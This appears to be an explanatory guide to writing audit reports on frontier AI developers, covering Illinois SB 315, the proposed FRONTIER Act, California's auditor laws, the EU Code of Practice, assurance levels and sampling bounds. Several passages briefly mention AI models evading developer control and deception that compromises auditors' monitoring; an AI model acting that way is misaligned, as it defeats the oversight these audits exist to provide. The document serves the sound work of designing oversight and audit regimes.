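# Audit reports on frontier AI developers: how to state findings and corrective actions

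## What a frontier AI audit report is and which laws call for one

A frontier AI audit report is a signed document in which an independent outside auditor records how well a developer of the most capable AI models guards against catastrophic risk. It describes what the auditor examined, where the developer fell short and what the developer should change. Accountants have written similar reports on company finances for more than a century, but the practice is new for AI. The first US state law to require these audits dates from July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

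Such laws apply to few companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains the largest general-purpose models, which American legislators identify by the amount of computation used to train them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model must also be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a weather-forecasting system would not qualify, however large.

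"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in these texts than in ordinary speech. Illinois defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not enacted, has almost the same definition, but it adds cyber weapons to the list and judges the model's help by whether it is publicly available rather than whether it is expert-level.

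A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, therefore falls outside both texts, whatever the total harm. But the definition does cover risk that has not yet turned into harm, so an auditor can report a grave shortfall at a company where nothing has gone wrong.

An auditor works mainly from the developer's frontier AI framework, a published account of how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In it, the company sets out the level of capability at which it will treat a model as dangerous, which safeguards then apply, who reviews them before release, and how it responds to incidents. The framework also covers the security of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Illinois prescribes the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide nearly all of the content.

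### Audits, model evaluations and system cards

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, for example by counting how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model and reports test results, most of them the developer's own. Illinois requires developers to produce a transparency report at each release and lets them use a system card for it. In this report, larger developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

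An audit starts from these documents and checks them against the company's records and practices. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, and the system card reports the result and says that only vetted customers may use the model's full abilities. An auditor would ask for the customer list, draw a sample and look for the vetting records. If a fifth of the sampled customers had no record, neither the evaluation score nor the system card would have shown it. An auditor may run evaluations too, but as evidence about the company's safeguards. California's SB 813 has the same emphasis. It defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

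According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the Illinois act is new because it adds independent verification. Recent frameworks in California, New York and the European Union generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

An auditor can assess a developer's compliance or the adequacy of its arrangements. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what a law or its own framework says. For example, if the framework requires outside specialists to test every new model for two weeks before release, the auditor checks contracts and release dates to see whether they did. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the arrangements are good enough to address the danger, such as whether two weeks of testing by those specialists would be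 likely to catch a dangerous model.

The difference matters because the developer writes the framework. A developer that fully complies with a weak framework can receive a clean compliance report, while one that breaks an ambitious framework in some small respect can receive a worse report. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would limit that problem by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

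The Illinois and federal compliance audits also differ in scope. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks, which requires developers to publish transparency reports as well as follow their frameworks. The federal auditor would check compliance with the framework alone. A developer that skipped a transparency report would therefore have a problem in an Illinois audit, but not necessarily in a federal one.

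Only the federal bill would require adequacy assessments. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that the Under Secretary would license, would carry them out and judge whether a company meets the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The assessor would have to compare an expected gain with an expected loss, but there is no agreed method for estimating either, and the bill doesn't supply one. Each organisation that applies for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate, so two licensed assessors could disagree about the same company.

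Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that safety auditing is most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. The compliance audit better meets that condition, since a second auditor with the same records should reach much the same result. The adequacy assessment comes closer to showing whether the safeguards would hold, which is what most people would want to know, but it depends far more on the assessor's judgement.

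### Who reads the report

The developer's board has to decide whether to release a model, whether to keep a released model running, and what to fix first. Directors therefore need to know which safeguard is weak, on which product, and how bad the consequences could be. A general statement that safeguards need strengthening is of little use to them.

A regulator decides whether the developer has broken the law and whether the danger calls for intervention. In Illinois, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A well-evidenced compliance finding could become the core of such a case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Compliance findings alone would not settle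 that decision, which depends on how likely and how near the harm is.

Customers, researchers, journalists and other members of the public have to decide how far to believe what the company says about its own safety. They would see a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Their interest in detail is hard to reconcile with the board's, because the facts engineers need to repair a safeguard would often also help an attacker get around it.

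### The legal position in December 2026

Illinois is the only US state whose law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI and the first to mandate independent third-party safety audits; California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which legislators modelled much of it, contain no such duty. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Because the act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no date for the first report, the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

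Until then, an outside audit of an American frontier developer depends on the company's consent. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia gave a form of consent in September 2026 by signing an accord on AI with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), describes the accord as voluntary and largely concerned with voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A signatory that never hires an external auditor would break a public commitment, but the accord itself imposes no legal penalty.

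On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to use them. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how it will designate IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them. Under an express provision of the law, no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. BSA, a software trade association with reservations about third-party audits, welcomed the amendments of 24 August that made this clear and removed a proposed state commission on AI standards. The companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from that date bars unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits. Bogen called the two laws a first step towards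 a system with more required or expected audits, which seems right because they set rules for auditors before the state has made audits mandatory.

The only federal measure is a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill would require both kinds of review and would classify developers by revenue or spending as well as by computing power. The thresholds below all apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and all include the revenue or spending of affiliates.

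| Category | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Period measured | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: large frontier developer | over $500 million | no test | preceding calendar year | annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | preceding 36 months | annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | preceding 36 months | annual compliance audit and ongoing adequacy assessment |

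These tests would apply to different companies. A company with $200 million of revenue and $3 billion of development spending over three years would need a compliance audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company with $600 million of revenue last year but only $800 million of development spending over three years would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

Under the federal bill, large developers would have a year from enactment to arrange their first compliance audit. Very large developers would have a year to retain an IVO, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for the work. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, the compliance audit deadline would fall in January 2028, the month the Illinois duty begins. If the Under Secretary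 used the full 180 days and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, very large developers would have until about July 2028 to retain one.

The bill looks unlikely to be enacted that soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be eligible for a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would widen the duty to report safety incidents. It would also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build their successors with few people involved) and submit it to audit.

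The FRONTIER Act also has only a few weeks left to pass, because bills lapse if they are not enacted before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number and take it through committee from the beginning. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but as of 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could reach final legislation, and no agreement on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

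As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own third-party audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risk, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause targets. Trahan's reported revision would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, so the Illinois audit might survive. The Illinois act also lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent, provided those requirements include independent third-party audits.

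## What the legal texts say the report must contain

Illinois's SB 315 lists seven items that an auditor's report must include. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, repeats that list almost word for word for its compliance audit. It has a separate seven-item list for the assessment reports that IVOs would write about very large developers. California's AB 1405, in the text that CalMatters reproduces, lists six items for any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The Illinois wording used here comes from the General Assembly's engrossed text, the version that left the Senate.

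| | Illinois audit and FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act assessment | California AB 1405 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Illinois: the act's section on frameworks; FRONTIER Act: the developer's own framework | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | controls necessary for compliance with state law |
| Scope | methodology only | scope, period covered, methods | scope and objectives |
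| Evidence | nature of the information reviewed | materials reviewed | documentation needed to show the basis of the results |
| Limits of the work | not listed | any limitations on the assessment | matters not assessed and material gaps in evidence or access |
| Main conclusion | whether the developer "substantially complied" | detailed assessment of adequacy | results, and whether the company followed its internal safety protocols |
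| Problems | material deviations, with explanation and rationale | any failure, deficiency or material weakness | each deficiency |
| Repairs | any recommendations for improving compliance processes | corrective actions necessary to reach the standard | measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate |
| Internal controls | detailed assessment, including the powers of senior staff | governance, monitoring and mitigation, as part of adequacy | the subject of the whole audit |
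| Independence | procedures for managing conflicts, and any conflicts | certificate that the IVO has none | not listed |
| Sign-off | list of personnel; lead auditor certifies the results | lead partner certifies accuracy, completeness, competence, independence and compliance with the rules | signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law |

An Illinois auditor must describe the information reviewed but has no express duty to report what the developer withheld or which months the audit covered. AB 1405 is much stricter on evidence and limits. None of these laws requires the report to give a deadline for a repair or name the person responsible for it, so a report that complies with any of them could still leave a regulator with nothing to check six months later.

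The FRONTIER Act would set the most demanding certification requirement. The IVO's lead partner would have to certify that the assessment report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". Financial auditors usually promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An assessor who saw only part of a developer's systems could hardly sign the federal certificate honestly unless the report fully described what the assessor could not access.

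### What the compliance auditor has to check

The Illinois auditor tests compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning all of the act's section 10, which covers more than the framework and the transparency reports. A large developer must also review its framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

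The ban on misleading statements could become a large part of the auditor's work because, read literally, it requires the auditor to compare the company's public statements about its safeguards with its records. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so it is outside the audit. If an auditor discovered that a developer had concealed an incident from the state, the auditor would have to connect this to a requirement in section 10, such as a promise in the framework about how the company responds to incidents.

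The federal compliance auditor has a narrower job under the FRONTIER Act. The required contents of the report don't include whether a developer's published framework meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, so the auditor would not have to report a shortfall. At a very large developer, the IVO would probably notice it. Smaller developers have no IVO, so the Under Secretary's staff would have to find it themselves. Under the Illinois act, the auditor would at least have to confirm that the framework addresses the act's ten topics, though one vague sentence on each might be enough.

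Both compliance lists also call for a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, a term neither text defines. Read narrowly, it covers the arrangements for making employees follow the framework, such as a sign-off before each release or a senior manager with the power to stop one. A broader reading adds the safeguards themselves, including the filters on a model's answers and the security around its weights. The narrow reading fits the words that follow, which concern senior personnel responsible for implementation. The broad reading is also plausible, and it would require a compliance audit to assess much of the safeguards' adequacy. An auditor should state which reading the report uses, because "we found the internal controls effective" means very different things under each.

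### "Substantially complied"

The main conclusion of a compliance audit is whether the developer has "substantially complied". Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act sets a threshold for substantial compliance.

Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments. One developer keeps 39 but releases a model without the outside testing for biological misuse that it had promised. Another does all its testing but files eight internal reviews late. By simple count, the first complied with 97.5% of its framework and the second with 80%. Judged by danger to the public, the second plainly did better. The wording would let an auditor use either approach, or a mixture, without disclosing which.

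The texts don't define "material deviation" either, or connect it to substantial compliance. An auditor could list three material deviations and still conclude that the developer substantially complied. The item on deviations calls for a description of "material deviations" but an explanation of "any deviation", so the auditor may have to explain minor lapses as well. The auditor must also give the deviation's "rationale", presumably the developer's reason for it. A careful auditor would attribute that reason to the developer and say whether the evidence supports it, to avoid appearing to endorse the company's excuse.

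These ambiguities matter because both texts require a large developer to "comply with" its framework, not just to comply substantially. A report that finds substantial compliance but lists deviations therefore doesn't clear the company, and may give a prosecutor evidence of a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a breach of the transparency section could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer would have good reason to argue during the audit that a lapse was not material. Auditors can best protect themselves by setting the test for materiality in writing before the work begins, when nobody yet knows which answer will suit the company.

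Both texts have weak requirements on corrective actions. The report must include "any recommendations" for improving the policies and processes that ensure compliance, so an auditor with no recommendations can leave this item empty. The item also covers only the developer's processes, not the hazard itself. For the developer that skipped its biological testing, the auditor would naturally recommend a rule that no model is released until someone confirms the test was done, but would not have to recommend testing the model already in use.

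### Failures, deficiencies and material weaknesses

Items (D) and (E) of the FRONTIER Act's assessment report deal directly with problems. Item (D) covers "any identified failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Item (E) covers the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" those levels, whether in the framework, governance, risk monitoring or mitigation.

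Section 2 of the bill defines 22 terms but not "failure", "deficiency" or "material weakness", and other provisions do little to clarify them. Applicants for an IVO licence would have to propose a procedure for remedying "any identified deficiency", so "deficiency" seems to cover anything that needs correction. The rules on revoking a licence use "failure" for a problem identified in a report, for a model's failure to reach the required standard, and for a developer's failure to carry out repairs. No duty in the bill depends on which of the three labels an assessor chooses. An assessor will therefore have to define its own grading scale in the report.

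But the list of problems would matter a great deal to the assessor. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The only exception is if the IVO had identified the relevant failure, deficiency or material weakness, had recommended adequate corrective actions, and can attribute the shortfall to the developer's failure to carry them out. The bill shields licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would be their main risk. It would therefore be safest for an IVO to report every conceivable weakness and recommend a fix for each. A report with 140 ungraded findings would protect the IVO well but would do little to help a board decide what to fix first.

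The list of contents also omits two conclusions that readers will need. After each assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's determination of whether the company conformed to its framework, but the list doesn't require the IVO to make that determination. An IVO must also issue a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding of "acceptable levels" no longer holds, but the list requires only a "detailed assessment" of adequacy, not a yes-or-no answer. The drafters evidently expected both conclusions, and the bill allows the Under Secretary to add them by regulation. Until that happens, an assessor should include them anyway.

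In a supplemental report, the IVO must describe the information that prompted the report, assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, and set out any further corrective actions. The required contents of the regular report do not include an assessment of imminence, even though an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

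### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The whole assessment report depends on the bill's test, which requires mitigation to "ensure" that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In simplified form, the developer passes if B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

The test compares total expected benefits with total expected losses, so a model can pass without a cheap and clearly worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $40 billion a year and a 1% annual chance of an incident costing $500 billion. Its expected loss is $5 billion a year, so it passes comfortably. A $20 million safeguard that cut the chance to 0.2% would reduce the expected loss by $4 billion a year, 200 times the safeguard's cost. But since the model passes without it, the safeguard isn't "necessary to achieve"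 the standard, and its absence is arguably not a deficiency in achieving it.

An assessor could reach the opposite conclusion because of the word "ensure". Nobody can measure the chance of such an incident to within a percentage point. If the assessor thinks it could be as high as 10%, the expected loss at that upper end is $50 billion and the model fails. The safeguard cuts the risk by a factor of five, so with it the upper figure falls to $10 billion and the model passes. Given the same facts, one assessor would find nothing wrong and another would find a material weakness, depending on how much certainty each thinks "ensure" requires.

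The comparison also sets catastrophic risk alone, as the bill defines it, against benefits of any kind. The bill does not specify whether the developer's profits are a benefit, over how many years to count, or whether to subtract benefits that people would have got from a rival's model anyway. For a model that speeds up medical research, these choices could easily change the result by more than any safeguard would.

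The definition compares the benefits of "a frontier model" with "its" catastrophic risk, so an assessor should reach a separate conclusion for each model. A developer should not be able to offset the risk of a dangerous specialist model with the benefits of a popular and fairly harmless one.

### What California leaves to later rules

AB 1405 is the only enacted text here that requires the report to give a remedy for each deficiency. The auditor must describe the technical, operational or governance measures that would reasonably address the deficiency, but only "if appropriate". The law does not define "deficiency" or require the auditor to rank deficiencies or give an overall opinion. The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the state's Government Operations Agency may add regulations. The auditor must give the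 report to the audited company, but the law does not provide for sending it to the state.

A licensed accountant's report counts as covering all six items in the California statute if it addresses the same subject matter and follows professional standards, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Audits of two similar companies may therefore look quite different, since one may be organized around the six items and the other around an accountant's formal opinion.

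SB 813 does not list what an audit report must contain. The chaptered text on GovBuddy prescribes only an annual report by each IVO about itself, with summaries of its methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application details. The agency must try to align its criteria for designation with existing audit standards. It must also have procedures for considering whether an IVO should lose its designation because of material misrepresentations in audit reports or poor documentation.

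SB 813's drafting history helps explain why so little remains. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have had a new state commission write minimum compliance standards covering existing legal requirements, and advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceeded those requirements. The amendments recorded by CalMatters also changed the definition of an audit. A late draft defined it as an assessment of whether a model "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" that state law makes necessary. The enacted definition concerns the company's internal controls instead.

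Legislators also reduced the legal weight of a favourable result. The first version of the bill to deal with AI would have given developers a defence to injury claims if a designated body had certified their model. Legislators weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care, then removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but not conclusive. This reduces the pressure on auditors to issue a certificate, which probably makes their reports more candid.

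### The European Model Report

In Europe the developer writes the main document. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to giving the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model and on how they assess and reduce its risks. The code is voluntary (CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University), and providers may show compliance with the EU AI Act by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

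*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies provide before or at release. It names four risks that every signatory must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The US definitions of catastrophic risk have no separate category for manipulation, so if an auditor reuses European evidence for an Illinois audit, some of it won't fit.

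The code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption may prove more important, since few organisations can test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons.

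An Illinois auditor could use a Model Report and the external test results as evidence, but would have to check them against the company's records, as with any system card or evaluation.

### Which yardstick to audit against

Supporters of auditing against the developer's own framework can argue that others can easily check the result. Bogen's remark that audits work best against defined expectations is a version of this argument. The California Chamber of Commerce's witness made a related one at a legislative hearing. According to Citizen Portal's summary, she called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry would encourage inconsistent audits. She was objecting to registering auditors in general, but her complaint applies more strongly to adequacy assessments, where the assessor has to supply much of the standard as well as apply it.

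Another objection is the amount of work that frequent assessments require. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, opposed a draft of the EU code that expected assessments of adherence and adequacy every six months. It argued that these would divert safety engineers to "producing redundant documentation" and that companies should report when a model's risk changes significantly. The FRONTIER Act would also require assessments at least every six months. The objection is reasonable for a stable product, but frontier developers release new models so often that an annual assessment could miss a whole generation of them. The bill's separate reports on new information would only partly solve this, because an assessor who is not looking for changes may not learn of them.

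Those on the other side want an outsider to judge safety itself. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a statement from his office that independent evaluations would help ensure AI "remains safe and beneficial". Even an accurate audit can't do that if it checks a developer against a weak framework, but the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment would catch a developer that complied with its framework only because the framework required almost nothing.

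The Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405 at the same hearing, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. But the comparison doesn't support either yardstick, because a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company didn't write, and doesn't judge whether the business does society more good than harm. The closest equivalent for AI would be an external standard for safeguards, detailed enough for two auditors to apply in the same way.

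Signatories to the EU code recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. Someone must still decide what the state of the art is, and in a field this young there may be only two or three companies to compare. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on a model's capabilities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The developer still chooses the tiers, but it can't change them at the last minute to suit a release.

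Checking compliance with a framework is also less objective than its supporters suggest. It works well when the developer has committed to something specific, such as two weeks of outside testing. If the developer has committed to "safeguards appropriate to the risk", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and so has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer that wants an easy audit can write vague commitments, and the vaguer they are, the more the result depends on the auditor.

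A more serious problem with the adequacy yardstick is who decides what is adequate. How much catastrophic risk the public should bear in return for better medicines or cheaper software is a political question, and the FRONTIER Act would let a private organisation chosen by the developer answer it first. Because IVOs' methods would differ, a developer could choose the most lenient one. The threat of losing its licence would discourage an IVO from being too lenient, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

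Even if Congress doesn't amend the bill, an assessor can reduce this problem by reporting the estimated risk, with its range, separately from the estimated benefits and the assumptions behind them. The assessor can also explain how adding each missing safeguard would change the risk. The Under Secretary could then accept the technical findings and substitute a different view of the benefits. If the report contained only the final verdict, the Under Secretary would have to accept the assessor's political judgments along with the technical findings.

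## Stating the scope, the evidence and the limits of access

Readers cannot interpret a finding until they know what the auditor examined. "Every customer we sampled had a vetting record" could describe one product in one week or the whole company over a year. The auditor should therefore open the report by stating the models and internal uses covered, the period, the criteria, the materials reviewed, the people interviewed, the tests run and who paid for the work.

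### Models, dates, records and money

A frontier developer has many more models than the public sees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list preview builds for business partners, versions tuned for single customers, copies of the weights in customers' data centres, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds good controls on the flagship product but misses a riskier system elsewhere.

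The auditor can state the scope by listing the models and uses covered, those left out, and the reason for each omission. The list should include internal uses, even of models that customers can't access. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require assessments of very large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from release.

Auditors should take similar care with dates. A filter test run on 14 May shows only how the filter worked that day. To conclude that it worked from January to June, the auditor needs evidence from across those months, such as daily logs or a record of every change to the filter. The auditor should also date the framework used to judge the developer, because developers revise their frameworks. If a company relaxed a testing commitment in April, the auditor should judge a March release against the version in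 force in March.

In Illinois, an auditor might be able to describe the information reviewed as just "policies, logs and interviews", but a report is more useful if it says whether the auditor read the original logs or a summary the company prepared, how many people the auditor interviewed and in which roles, and whether a manager or company lawyer sat in. The auditor should also report any restrictions on handling the material. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer make its compliance auditor read documents on the premises and forbid notes or copies. Those restrictions may be sensible for documents that would help a thief, but an auditor who kept no copy can't easily recheck a figure later.

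The bill would forbid a developer from tying the compliance auditor's pay to the result, and would bar either side from having a financial interest in the other. The auditor would still want to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically treat a client as material to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of annual fees, and that AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier developers. The bill does not require the report to mention the fee, so the auditor should disclose what share of its annual revenue comes from the developer, along with any consulting work for the same company.

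### The four AI Assurance Levels

How far a reader can rely on a conclusion depends largely on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. At each higher level, the auditor has to trust the company less and can rule out more kinds of error. The conclusions below paraphrase the paper's examples.

| Level and duration | Access | Conclusion it can support | What the auditor could still miss |
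|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; practice that departs from the documents; undisclosed models |
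| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision and incident records; staff across several functions | the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
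| AAL-3, high: several years | full access to the internals of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | the company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

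The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and said AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given enough investment. It gives possible dates in 2027 for AAL-3 and AAL-4, but expresses considerable doubt about both.

An AAL-1 engagement is probably too weak for the audits that Illinois requires. At that level, auditors rely heavily on the company's formal statements. The paper that defines the levels acknowledges that some standards in other fields would not count this work as an audit. Any conclusion about the company's processes also holds only for the one system tested. The Illinois requirements apply across the company, so auditing them needs something closer to AAL-2.

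Cost is not a strong reason to stop at AAL-1, and a shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious obstacle to going higher. The paper estimates, very loosely, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year. For a company just over the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue.

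The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors to all information "reasonably necessary" for their work, which might include AAL-3 access. But AAL-3 audits are meant to be funded by someone other than the developer, and the bill lets the developer pay its compliance auditor. An audit under the bill could therefore meet AAL-3 for access but not for independence.

The levels describe confidence, so an AAL-3 auditor could report with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. It would be clearer to give a level beside each main conclusion than a single level for the whole report. An auditor might have months of records on release decisions but only a policy document on the security of the weights. Putting "AAL-2" on the cover would then overstate the evidence about the weights, and a reader might assume that strong protection of the public product extended to them.

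### How far a sample can carry a claim

Even an auditor with full access rarely checks every record. To test whether a developer vets its customers, for example, an auditor might pick 60 customers at random. Even if all 60 have a vetting record, the share of all customers without one could still be well above zero.

Call that share p. One randomly chosen customer has a record with probability 1 − p, so n customers all have records with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor then asks how large p could be before a clean sample became surprising, with "surprising" conventionally meaning a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

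p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60 the bound is about 4.9%. If the company has 10,000 customers, nearly 490 of them could lack a vetting record and the auditor would still have a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample. It takes 299 clean records to bring the bound below 1%. For clean samples of more than about 30 records, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates the bound well. One missing record among 60 raises the upper bound to about 7.7%.

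The auditor should therefore write "we found no exceptions in a random sample of 60 from 10,000 customers, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.9%". "The developer vets its customers" would be a much stronger claim than the sample can support.

The calculation is also valid only if the auditor drew at random from a complete list. If the company's list leaves out customers who signed up through a reseller, the sample provides no evidence about them. Even with a complete list, if resellers brought in 3% of customers, a random sample of 60 has a 16% chance of including none of those customers. An auditor who knows that resellers follow a different vetting procedure should sample their customers separately and report a separate bound for them.

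The formula is too pessimistic for small populations when the auditor has checked most of the items, because only the few unchecked ones could still be faulty. If a company made 80 configuration changes and the auditor found 60 randomly chosen ones in order, the auditor can conclude at the same level of confidence that at most two of the other 20 are faulty. If the company released four models, the auditor should check all four.

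The formula works much better for routine controls than for attacks. If 1,000 randomly chosen user requests produce no dangerous answer, the bound is 0.3%. For a service handling 10 million requests a day, that still allows about 30,000 dangerous answers daily. An attacker also rewrites the same request until it works, so a clean random sample provides almost no evidence of how hard the safeguard is to defeat.

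### Reporting model tests honestly

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers used it badly. Capability elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities, includes rewriting prompts, supplying tools and allowing repeated attempts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), states that weak elicitation can lead testers to underestimate a model, and that they can also misjudge it by tuning their methods too closely to a particular test. The guidance recommends that testers document every adjustment, why they made it and how it changed the result.

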